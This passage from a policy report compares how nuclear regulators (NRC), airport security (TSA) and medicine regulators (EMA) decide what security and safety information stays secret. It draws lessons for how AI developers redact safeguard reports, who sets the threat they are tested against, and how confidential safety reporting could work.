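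The regulation, eCFR's *Protection of Safeguards Information*, covers a site's full security plan, alarm layouts, patrol schedules, and the size, weapons and arrival times of the response force. It covers drawings of the security system only if they show features that the public can't easily see.

Some of the secrecy expires. The schedule of a fuel shipment loses its protection 10 days after the last shipment in the series. Inspection reports stay secret where they reveal a weakness that the plant hasn't corrected. After the repair, the NRC considers whether disclosure would endanger other plants with similar systems. AI developers could apply the same rule to jailbreaks.

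The NRC must "apply the minimum restrictions needed" to protect the public. Each time it issues a rule or order under section 147, it has to tell Congress what it intends to protect, why disclosure would be dangerous, and why a lighter restriction wouldn't be enough. Anyone refused a document can ask a court to decide whether it qualifies for protection. The first page of each protected document names the official who decided that it qualifies. The state AI laws require a reason for each redaction but not the name of the person who decided on it.

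Some rules have still been too cautious despite this duty. In June 2026 the NRC (2026) said its own rules for handling the information electronically were "very restrictive" and didn't match the threat. People generally have to store and read the information on computers that aren't connected to an outside network, which is a particular burden for companies designing new reactors. The NRC proposed letting authorised readers view it over secure networks.

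### Who may read it

A reader of Safeguards Information needs an established "need to know", an FBI criminal records check, and a background check or similar evidence of trustworthiness. Some officials are exempt from the checks because of their jobs.

Anyone who breaks the rules can face a civil penalty, whether or not they work for a licensed company. Under section 223 of the Act, a wilful violation is also a crime, with a maximum of two years in prison, or 20 if the person intended to injure the United States or help a foreign country. An outside evaluator who leaked an AI safeguard report would mainly risk a lawsuit over a contract or trade secrets. Stronger penalties might make developers more willing to share, but they could also deter employees from reporting problems.

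Section 147 does not authorize the NRC to withhold information from the congressional committees that oversee it. No comparable rule applied to Anthropic when it refused to send a House of Commons committee the full text of METR's assessment.

### Mock attacks and two reports to Congress

The public can't read a plant's security plan, but it gets some evidence of whether the plan works. The NRC has staged mock attacks on plants since 1991, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Since 2005, federal law has required these "force-on-force" exercises at least once every three years.

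The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes how its mock-attack inspections worked in 2025. Inspectors toured the site, studied where the guards would stand, and rehearsed attacks on a model of the plant. They wrote scenarios aimed at possible weak points, with help from active-duty members of US Special Operations Command. A mock attack team then tried to reach and "destroy" enough equipment to damage the reactor core or the pool of used fuel. Both sides used simulated weapons, and a separate shift of guards protected the plant during the exercise.

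The attackers' abilities came from the "design basis threat", the government's description of the attack a plant must be able to defeat. The details of those abilities are Safeguards Information.

Each year the NRC reports the results to two congressional committees. The law calls for a classified and an unclassified version, although the NRC (2026) told Congress in June that the classified form was due only "if needed". The non-public companion to the 2025 report carries the marking "Official Use Only", which is less restrictive than classification. The public version gives these results for 17 inspections at power plants and one at a nuclear fuel facility:

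| Outcome | Exercises | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | 30 | The guards carried out the approved strategy effectively |
| Marginal | 1 | The attackers "destroyed" some of the equipment in a vital set, but not all of it |
| Ineffective | 2 | The guards did not carry out the strategy effectively |
| Indeterminate | 0 | A problem with the exercise made the result unreliable |
| Cancelled | 3 | Bad weather stopped two and a lapse in government funding stopped one |

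About 6% of the completed exercises were therefore ineffective. The report also shows that between zero and two exercises were ineffective each year from 2018 to 2025. But it doesn't name the sites that failed in 2025, so people living near a plant can't tell whether theirs was one of the two. Nor does it explain how the attackers succeeded or how strong the attacking force was. The NRC rated every ineffective exercise since 2018 as a finding of "very low" security significance, and readers don't have the details they would need to dispute that.

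Other figures are harder to interpret. NRC inspectors recorded 64 security findings in 2025, 48% fewer than in 2024, although the number of inspections fell by only 10%. The NRC attributed much of the drop to fewer problems in areas such as cybersecurity and access control, but also to its June 2025 instruction that inspectors examine only the minimum number of samples unless a plant performed poorly. Readers can't tell how much of the drop came from better security and how much from less searching, and the same problem affects counts of jailbreaks.

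### Who runs the test

Earlier results were much worse. *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026) reports that mock attackers achieved their goal at 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998, even though the owners had strengthened security beforehand. Edwin Lyman, director of nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, writes that the embarrassed industry then persuaded the NRC to end the programme. Staff who objected leaked their concerns to the press, and the publicity forced the NRC to restore it. In this case, public knowledge of overall failures helped preserve the test, although Lyman took part in these disputes and is a longstanding critic of the NRC.

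The public may soon get fewer results from NRC exercises. In *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program*, Michael King (2026), the agency's senior staff official, proposed that the NRC stop calling exercises "effective" or "ineffective". He argued that the labels had created a "win or lose" mindset and that artificial features of the exercises could distort the outcome. He acknowledged that the annual report would need a new format because there would be no formal outcomes to count, and that people might think plants had become less accountable.

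The commissioners approved the change in April. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026) records that they also went further than King had proposed. After the current three-year cycle ends in 2028, plants will run their own exercises while the NRC observes. NRC official Jeremy Groom told Nuclear News that the agency would still choose the target and that plants' knowledge of their own sites would make the scenarios more realistic.

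Lyman considers the change legally dubious because Congress had required the NRC to conduct the evaluations and reduce conflicts of interest. The industry made a similar proposal before the September 2001 attacks, and the leader of the NRC's testing team called that proposal "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford".

Groom and King have a reasonable point about training, since guards may learn more from exercises that aren't graded. But the grades are also the main public evidence that the defences work. The NRC could stop grading the exercises and still publish how often the attackers reached their target.

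The agency is also cutting routine inspections. King's plan was to cut annual security inspection hours per plant from 287 to between 149 and 170. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026), inspectors stationed at the plants will keep watching daily security, while specialists visit to examine samples of the work. Lyman objects that the resident inspectors are already overworked and lack specialised security training.

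### How a plant's opponents can see the evidence

People who oppose a nuclear licence can ask to take part in an NRC hearing, and may request Safeguards Information that bears on their case. They have to pass the usual checks and show a need to know. If only the originator holds the information, it makes the first decision. If the NRC's staff also have it, as they would for a security plan submitted for approval, the staff decide. Under the eCFR text, disputes over need to know go to the hearing's presiding officer, so a company can't decide alone to withhold its plan from an opponent.

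The presiding officer can issue a protective order, which may require readers to sign a nondisclosure agreement and limit how they use the material. An opponent's expert can then challenge the security plan in a closed session. The public may learn the outcome without learning which security details, such as a particular door or alarm, were in dispute.

Opponents of a nuclear project can request access to sensitive evidence, but under federal court rulings they can't count on a closed hearing every time that evidence matters. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a citizens' group, challenged the NRC over used-fuel storage at the Diablo Canyon plant in California. In 2006 the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled that security concerns might justify changing the procedures for an environmental review, but did not excuse the NRC from considering terrorist attacks. In 2011 the same court upheld the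 NRC's refusal to give the group a closed hearing on the sensitive evidence.

They will also have less time. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) describes a rule that aims to finish most hearings in about a year, when many used to take several. The NRC's chairman said the rule preserves public participation, but background checks and disputes over access could use up much of the six months targeted for the simplest cases.

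### The dispute over spent fuel

Nuclear plants keep spent (used) fuel in pools of water for about five years, until it is cool enough to move into dry casks, and often much longer. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, how vulnerable this fuel was to terrorists. It requested a classified report within six months and an unclassified summary for the public.

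The Academies' 15-member committee delivered the classified report in July 2004, and the public version followed nine months later. The NRC (2005) told Congressman David Price that it had been discussing its security concerns about the text with the committee since August 2004. In late March, *Agencies Fight Over Report on Sensitive Atomic Wastes* (Wald, 2005) described a "semisecret debate" over the danger and how much of the argument to keep secret.

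By then, the NRC had already criticised the study in public. Congress had asked what it would do with the committee's advice, and the NRC (2005) replied in a letter to Senator Pete Domenici on 14 March. It said the committee had "identified some scenarios that are unreasonable" and could cause people to misunderstand the actual risk. According to Wald, the NRC also said that some of the committee's ideas, including moving more fuel from pools to casks, lacked a "sound technical basis". The study's director called the NRC's account "an incomplete and less-than-accurate characterisation", Nuclear Engineering International reported. The public couldn't judge the dispute until the Academies released their version three weeks later, on 6 April.

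Part of the disagreement was about which attacks to study. In a note to the National Research Council's published report, *Safety and Security of Commercial Spent Nuclear Fuel Storage* (2006), the Academies explained that the committee had looked for the worst physically realistic attack of each kind, even if it would take great skill or luck. The committee used these cases to show the full range of possible consequences, not to predict what would happen. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could reasonably worry that readers would mistake a worst case for a likely one. Anthropic faced the same choice in its 2025 safeguard report and concentrated on the most likely attacks.

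The published text made the argument about casks easier to judge. The committee had written only that the NRC "may conclude", after studying individual plants, that some should move their fuel into casks sooner. It had also suggested rearranging the fuel in pools at all plants to spread out the heat, which it thought would be cheap and quick. Because the text was public, a congressman could compare this suggestion in an open letter with the NRC's response, which was that it had given plants recommendations to consider (Price, 2005).

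The committee and the NRC disagreed less about secrecy than their dispute suggested. The committee agreed that nobody should publish information useful to terrorists. It had reworded some findings and removed sensitive details, but said the public version still contained all its findings and recommendations. The NRC (2005) told Congressman Edward Markey that this version kept the "vast majority" of the draft it had reviewed, and an NRC statement defended the agency's scrutiny as a way to balance security with openness. If both were right, most of the report was safe to publish and the long delay was over a small part of it.

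The committee also found that secrecy was slowing repairs. Plant operators and even NRC staff had trouble sharing information about the pools' weaknesses, and the committee couldn't get some of the information it needed, including details of the design basis threat. The National Research Council recommended sharing specific weaknesses with the industry, and thought the NRC could tell the public in general terms what threats it was considering and what it was doing about them.

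The NRC helped pay for the study, then reviewed the public text for security while disputing its conclusions. Similarly, Anthropic could redact METR's reviews of the company. A fairer procedure would give the security review to someone whose work the report doesn't judge, set a deadline for it, and stop the criticised party from publishing a rebuttal before the report comes out.

### What AI has and lacks

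| Feature | Nuclear plants | AI misuse safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Legal definition of secret details | Specific security details whose disclosure would significantly raise the risk of theft or sabotage | Broad grounds such as public safety and trade secrets |
| Threat to defend against | Set by the NRC | Chosen by each developer |
| Inspectors on site | Resident federal inspectors | METR staff at Anthropic, by agreement with the company |
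| Standard tests | Mock attacks every three years, which plants will run themselves after 2028 | None; outside testers use different methods and have different access |
| Vetted readers | Anyone with a need to know who passes the checks | Mostly people the developer chooses; the EU's AI Office and, from 2028, Illinois auditors have legal rights |
| Route of challenge | Licensing hearings and courts | Complaints to regulators or attorneys general, but no hearing before release |

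The most important feature of nuclear regulation that AI lacks is probably a threat defined by someone other than the company. The NRC decides what the attackers in a plant's security test can do, so the operator can't pass by assuming weak ones. A government institute with biologists and access to intelligence could write a confidential standard threat for all AI developers. The public would then know that every company had faced the same test, even if nobody published the details.

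Section 147 would also be a useful model for a narrower definition of what AI developers may hide. Such a definition could protect details such as a classifier's exact coverage, but would be hard to apply to an overall failure rate.

The comparison is weaker in other ways. The United States has a few dozen nuclear plants, all at fixed sites, and the NRC can visit every one within three years. An intruder can't test a plant's fence hundreds of times without anyone noticing, so details of its alarms and patrols can stay secret longer than those of a public chatbot's classifier.

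AI safeguards also change much faster than physical ones such as alarm systems, which may stay in place for years. A developer may adjust its classifier within days. A test every three years would miss whole generations of models. Inspectors would have to test each major release and keep checking it afterwards, which would leave far less time to vet readers or hear objections.

Even the NRC's annual totals would be difficult to copy for AI. The 2025 figures cover 18 sites, so the agency can report two failed exercises without revealing where the guards failed. Only a handful of companies make the most capable AI models. If a similar report showed that one of four had failed, attackers would try all four, and customers still wouldn't know which to avoid.

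## Aviation security secrecy and protected safety reporting

American aviation uses secrecy for two purposes. Some rules keep details of airport and aircraft security from the public so that attackers can't use them. Others make pilots' and mechanics' reports of their own mistakes confidential so that people continue to report them. AI developers give similar reasons for hiding what a classifier blocks and for keeping candid internal documents private, but aviation has decades of experience with both kinds of secrecy.

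### What counts as Sensitive Security Information

Sensitive Security Information (SSI) is unclassified information about transport security that the law keeps from the public. Congress created its legal basis in 1974, after a series of hijackings. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, took over the system after the attacks of September 2001. The SSI rules are in Part 1520 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

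The U.S. Code (2019) requires TSA to prohibit disclosure that would invade someone's privacy without good reason, reveal a trade secret or confidential business information, or be "detrimental to the security of transportation". That last test is much looser than the nuclear test, which requires a significant increase in the likelihood of theft or sabotage.

Part 1520 divides the information into 16 categories, which are listed in *Transportation Security Administration's Processes for Designating and Releasing Sensitive Security Information* (2007), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. The categories include security plans, threat information, vulnerability assessments, inspection findings, screening procedures, training materials and research. The sixteenth covers anything else that one of three senior officials designates in writing.

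An aviation rule from 1997 explains why the categories are so broad. According to the rule, criminals collect seemingly minor details to build up a picture of the whole security programme, so all of it needs protection. Attackers may well do this, but the argument sets no clear limit on what can be kept secret, and an AI developer could use it to withhold almost any fact about its safeguards.

Only "covered persons" may read sensitive security information (SSI), and they must have a work-related reason to do so. They include TSA staff and contractors, airport and aircraft operators, and owners of foreign ships. According to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Pseudo-Classification of Executive Branch Documents* (2014), they don't need a security clearance, and anyone who improperly discloses the information faces civil penalties but not prison. These light rules make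 it practical to share security details with the thousands of people who have to act on them.

TSA's SSI office reviews records before release and marks the passages that must be removed. Under TSA's *SSI Program*, an internal directive, the office also works with specialists to write guides that help staff recognise protected information. The head of TSA can overrule the office but must explain the decision in writing.

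### How a marking can end

Someone who already holds the information can ask the person who marked it to reconsider, or can file a formal challenge. John Roth, then inspector general of TSA's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), told Congress in *Transparency at TSA* (Roth, 2017) that appeals go to the director of the SSI office and then to the head of TSA, whose decision is final. He objected that the process was "structured to ratify" TSA's decisions because no outsider reviewed them.

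Congress tried to put a time limit on some of the secrecy. A provision in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 5441, Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2007* (2006) makes SSI available on request after three years, unless the department gives a written reason to keep it secret. Legislators expected that reason to describe a specific risk to the transport system.

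But the three-year rule doesn't apply to information in a current security plan or directive, or to current information in 12 other categories. These exceptions cover every category except the catch-all, so in practice the rule releases little except outdated material, and only when someone requests it.

The same law lets a party to a federal civil case get access to SSI by showing a substantial need for it and that getting equivalent information elsewhere would cause undue hardship. The judge sets the conditions, and anyone given access has to pass a background check like an aviation worker's. TSA can still block access by showing a risk of harm to the nation, and if the judge grants access anyway, TSA can appeal immediately. Before this law, TSA had refused such requests from litigants, although it let judges read the material privately.

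Congress also required the department to report every document it considered SSI in its entirety. TSA then updated its policies, and GAO found that 282 TSA documents on the first list, which covered three months, no longer qualified as entirely SSI. The next list covered all of 2006 and contained 118 documents from the whole department, only 13% of them from TSA. Having to list the documents seems to have encouraged TSA to reconsider their status, although the department may have redesignated some as mostly rather than entirely SSI.

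### Misuse of the label

Complaints about the SSI label began early. In January 2003 a screener at Dallas/Fort Worth Airport let a man through after his luggage had tested positive for an explosive, and the airport closed for more than an hour. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Security Information (SSI) and Transportation Security* says TSA declined to issue a report, saying that anything beyond very general comments would touch on SSI. Two years later, GAO found that TSA lacked adequate controls to ensure that staff applied the label consistently.

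One of the clearest cases of misuse involved a private company, Bayer. In August 2008 an explosion at its chemical plant in West Virginia killed two workers. The plant was on a river, so port security rules applied to it. Bayer's chief executive later testified that the company had invoked SSI partly to avoid a public debate about the large quantities of methyl isocyanate, a toxic chemical, stored there. The Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *American Communities' Right to Public Information Act* (2010) describes how Congress responded. Since October 2009, the law has prohibited anyone from using the SSI label to conceal a violation of law, inefficiency or error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition.

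In 2014 the House committee, with support from both parties, found that TSA had applied SSI inconsistently since 2004. The agency had labelled some information as SSI to avoid releasing it and had published other information against the advice of its own experts.

For example, several news organisations asked for a video of Congressman Jason Chaffetz going through airport screening. The SSI office found nothing in it that needed protection, but senior officials intervened and TSA blurred the pat-down. In another case, the press office put body-scanner images on TSA's blog although the SSI office had designated them as protected. The department later withheld 2,000 scanner images from a privacy group that requested them.

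Much of the testimony came from Andrew Colsky, a former director of the SSI office. He had clashed with senior staff, and some of his claims were secondhand, but internal emails supported his account of the video and the images. The committee also said TSA had made significant improvements after the investigation began.

TSA also applied the SSI label after the fact. Robert MacLean, an air marshal, revealed in 2003 that the agency planned to remove marshals from some flights despite warnings of a hijacking plot. DHS reversed the plan and called it a mistake. Three years later, TSA designated the information as SSI and fired MacLean for disclosing it. In January 2015, the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that a disclosure prohibited only by TSA's regulations could still qualify for whistleblower protection. An AI company's confidentiality agreement could create the same problem if staff can't tell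 in advance what it covers.

### The inspector general's redactions

Roth's office audits TSA and must report the results publicly, but TSA can mark parts of its reports as SSI. In July 2014 the office sent the department a draft audit of computer security at John F. Kennedy Airport. Most of the weaknesses concerned hazardous climates in computer rooms and missing fire protection, according to Nextgov's *TSA and Inspectors Tussle Over Redactions in JFK Tech Audit* (2015).

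TSA returned the draft three months later with several passages marked as SSI. The inspector general's office objected twice in writing to the head of TSA, who did not answer. In January 2015 the SSI office, which had marked the passages, refused to change them. Roth published the report with the redactions, and in the DHS Office of Inspector General's *IG Protests TSA's Edits of Audit Report* (2015) he accused TSA of abusing the SSI label.

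Roth pointed out that his office had already published similar findings about airports in Dallas and Atlanta. TSA was therefore inconsistent, but this doesn't prove that the Kennedy passages were harmless, because a weakness there might still have been open to attack. Other redactions are harder to defend. TSA tried to redact a sentence saying that passengers in an expedited lane didn't have to remove their shoes, belts or laptops, although that information was on its website. In 2016 it redacted six pieces of information from a summary of earlier audits, though MeriTalk noted that all six had already appeared in public reports. Roth wrote that "none of these redactions will make us safer."

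A later review by the DHS Office of Inspector General (2018) was more favourable to TSA. Inspectors examined 80 of the SSI office's reviews and found that staff followed their procedures but made some marking errors and used several outdated guides. HSToday reported that the error rate was 10% and that the inspectors considered none of the redactions unreasonable. The SSI office didn't consistently record challenges to its redactions, so nobody knew how many there had been. The evidence as a whole suggests that routine reviews were mostly sound and that the worst decisions involved material that could embarrass TSA.

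Roth had adopted a narrower rule for his own reports in 2014. He would redact material from ongoing criminal investigations and anything a law or executive order required him to withhold. For anything else, the agency had to describe the "specific, actual harm" that publication could cause, and Roth's office would decide whether to redact it. This kept TSA from hiding a passage by labeling it "For Official Use Only", but Roth still couldn't overrule an SSI marking.

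### The 67 failures

On 1 June 2015, ABC News reported that TSA screeners had failed to stop mock weapons or explosives in 67 of 70 covert tests. The testers worked for Roth's office, which had not yet finished its report.

Before then, officials had told the public only in general terms that screening had weaknesses. In September 2014, Roth's office published a summary titled "Vulnerabilities Exist in TSA's Checked Baggage Screening Operations" but kept the test results secret. Newspapers had obtained some earlier figures. In 2007, USA Today reported that screeners in Los Angeles had missed about 75% of fake bombs in TSA's own tests.

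The 2015 failure rate was about 96%. Although there were only seventy tests, the underlying rate for tests of the same kind would be at least 85% even with a generous allowance for chance. The total alone did not reveal how to get a weapon through. ABC's story did describe one method, a fake bomb taped to a tester's back, but a careful official summary could have left that out.

On the day of the story, Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson reassigned TSA's acting head and announced that the agency would retrain screeners, retest its equipment and run more covert tests. Johnson had already ordered some of these measures after a confidential briefing, so the leak did not prompt all of them. TSA also stopped letting randomly chosen passengers use the faster lanes without enrolling in its vetting programme. Roth later said that the covert tests, public scrutiny and new leaders had finally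 made TSA admit that it had to change. Roth was responsible for some of that scrutiny and so had an interest in this conclusion, but the sequence of events is consistent with it.

Official disclosure hardly changed. The summary that the inspector general's office published in September 2015 still left out the number of tests and the failure rate.

More recently, the department restricted a test result so tightly that it delayed fixes. According to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, undercover tests raised concerns about TSA screening, and investigators questioned whether machines could detect threats in shoes now that passengers could keep them on. In September 2025 the department classified a key finding as Top Secret and allowed only 13 people to see it, none of them in TSA's leadership. The inspector general issued the report in November, but by March 2026 TSA had not formally responded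 and the recommendations remained unresolved. The less strict SSI rules would normally have let TSA's managers read the finding.

### Confidential reports that people want to file

Aviation's other form of secrecy, protected safety reporting, grew out of a crash on 1 December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the TWA crew.

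The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation safety, responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots hesitated to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the space agency NASA took over the reports in 1976. NASA staff remove identifying details, add many of the reports to a public database, and alert the FAA and others to urgent hazards. The system has received more than two million reports, recently around 100,000 a year.

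The FAA can't use a safety report to punish the person who filed it unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. If the agency learns about a violation some other way, it can still record the violation. But it will waive the fine or suspension if the person reported the violation within 10 days, broke the rule unintentionally, and has no recorded violation from the previous five years. This gives people a reason to report without protecting deliberate violations.

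Part 193 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations protects information that companies and their staff give directly to the FAA. Before promising confidentiality, the FAA normally has to propose the reporting programme publicly and invite comments. It must also find that people would be less willing to provide the information if it became public, that receiving it helps the FAA do its job, and that keeping it confidential is consistent with safety. One such programme lets airline employees report errors to a small committee with members from the airline, the FAA and usually a union.

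The FAA can still disclose the information to correct a continuing danger or to help prosecute a crime. It can also publish anonymous summaries to explain changes to its rules. Part 193 doesn't bind private companies or the courts. In litigation over a 2006 crash in Lexington, Kentucky, a federal judge refused to treat an airline's voluntary safety reports as privileged.

The evidence that this reporting saved lives is encouraging but indirect. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, an alliance of regulators and companies, estimated that the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. The team used voluntary reports and flight data to choose its priorities. But airlines also adopted better terrain warnings and other technology in those years, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the reports. The number of reports isn't a measure of danger,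 since it also rises when people trust the system more.

A safety report also does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators reviewed voluntary reports and FAA data going back to 2011 and found that, at least once a month, a helicopter had come close enough to an airliner to trigger an instruction for its pilots to take evasive action. Despite these warnings, the FAA had not moved the helicopter route.

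### Audits and medicines

Companies that store other firms' data use two reports on their controls, one detailed and one public. An independent accountant examines the controls against standards set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The detailed report, SOC 2, describes the system, and its fuller "Type 2" form also describes each test of the controls and its result. The company gives it to customers and others who understand the system, usually under a nondisclosure agreement. The public report, SOC 3, contains the accountant's opinion but not the tests.

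The same auditor signs the confidential and public versions, which is useful because the company can't write a more flattering conclusion for the public. But an auditor can find several failures and still give a favourable overall opinion, and readers of the SOC 3 report won't see those failures. The company also pays the auditor and chooses much of the scope. An AI safeguard audit in this form would need to state how many tests failed.

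The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the European Union, goes much further. Under a policy it adopted in 2014, it publishes the clinical reports that companies submit when they apply to sell a drug. The agency presumes that most clinical data are not confidential. A company can propose redactions for commercially confidential information, but it must justify each one. The agency reviews the proposals, asks for better reasons if needed, and makes the final decision, which the company can challenge in court. Companies must also anonymise patients' information.

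In the first year of publication, starting in October 2016, the agency released about 1.3 million pages on 50 medicines. It accepted about a quarter of the commercial redactions that companies proposed, and the accepted ones affected only about 0.01% of the pages. Companies that expect a negotiation may ask for more than they need, so the rejected redactions weren't necessarily attempts to hide bad results. Still, the public would have seen less if the companies had made the final decision.

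This work takes staff. The agency suspended most publication at the end of 2018, when Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam, and did not resume the routine work until 2023.

| System | Who proposes secrecy | Who decides | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive Security Information | TSA staff or a covered company | TSA | Redacted records, sometimes only on request |
| Aviation safety reports | The law and the programme's rules | NASA or the FAA | Anonymous reports or summaries |
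| SOC 2 and SOC 3 | The company, under the audit standards | The company, which chooses who gets the detailed report | The auditor's opinion without the detailed tests |
| EMA clinical reports | The drug company | The EMA, subject to the courts | Nearly complete reports |

### What an AI regime could copy

Adopting the EMA's division of labour would make the greatest difference. A developer would propose each redaction to its safeguard report and explain the harm, and an outside authority would decide. The volume should be manageable, since the EMA published an average of 26,000 pages per medicine in its first year and Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 had 186. Judging the redactions would require specialists in biology and computer security, who are harder to find than people able to recognise a trade secret. To avoid delaying the public version, the developer could publish the report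 with its own redactions on release day, and the authority could later order it to restore passages.

AI laws could also borrow aviation's ban on using secrecy to hide errors or embarrassment. California's redaction rule implies a similar ban by listing the only permitted grounds, but an explicit one would help when a developer has mixed motives. The aviation ban had been in force for five years when TSA redacted the Kennedy Airport audit, so an AI version would need an independent appeal to be effective. The next best safeguard was Roth's ability to publish his objection, which at least let readers know that someone who had seen the hidden text thought it should be public.

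Any expiry rule should be stronger than TSA's three-year rule. A safeguard report may describe classifiers that the developer replaces within months. The developer could therefore review its redactions whenever it repairs a weakness or retires a system, without waiting for a request. A list of the most feasible weapons would still stay secret. Regulators could also require annual counts of redactions, challenges and reversals, which would reveal very little to an attacker.

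Confidential safety reporting would address failures that the safeguard report's writers don't know about, which no redaction rule can uncover. Engineers, contractors and outside testers could tell an independent body about filters that weren't running or near misses in customer vetting, and the body could warn other developers. Like NASA, the body should have no power to punish the people who report. But anonymity would be harder to preserve than in aviation, since only a few companies make the most capable models and a detailed account could identify both the company and the employee. The body might have to combine several reports before publishing anything, while sending urgent warnings privately. It would also need someone with the authority to order repairs.
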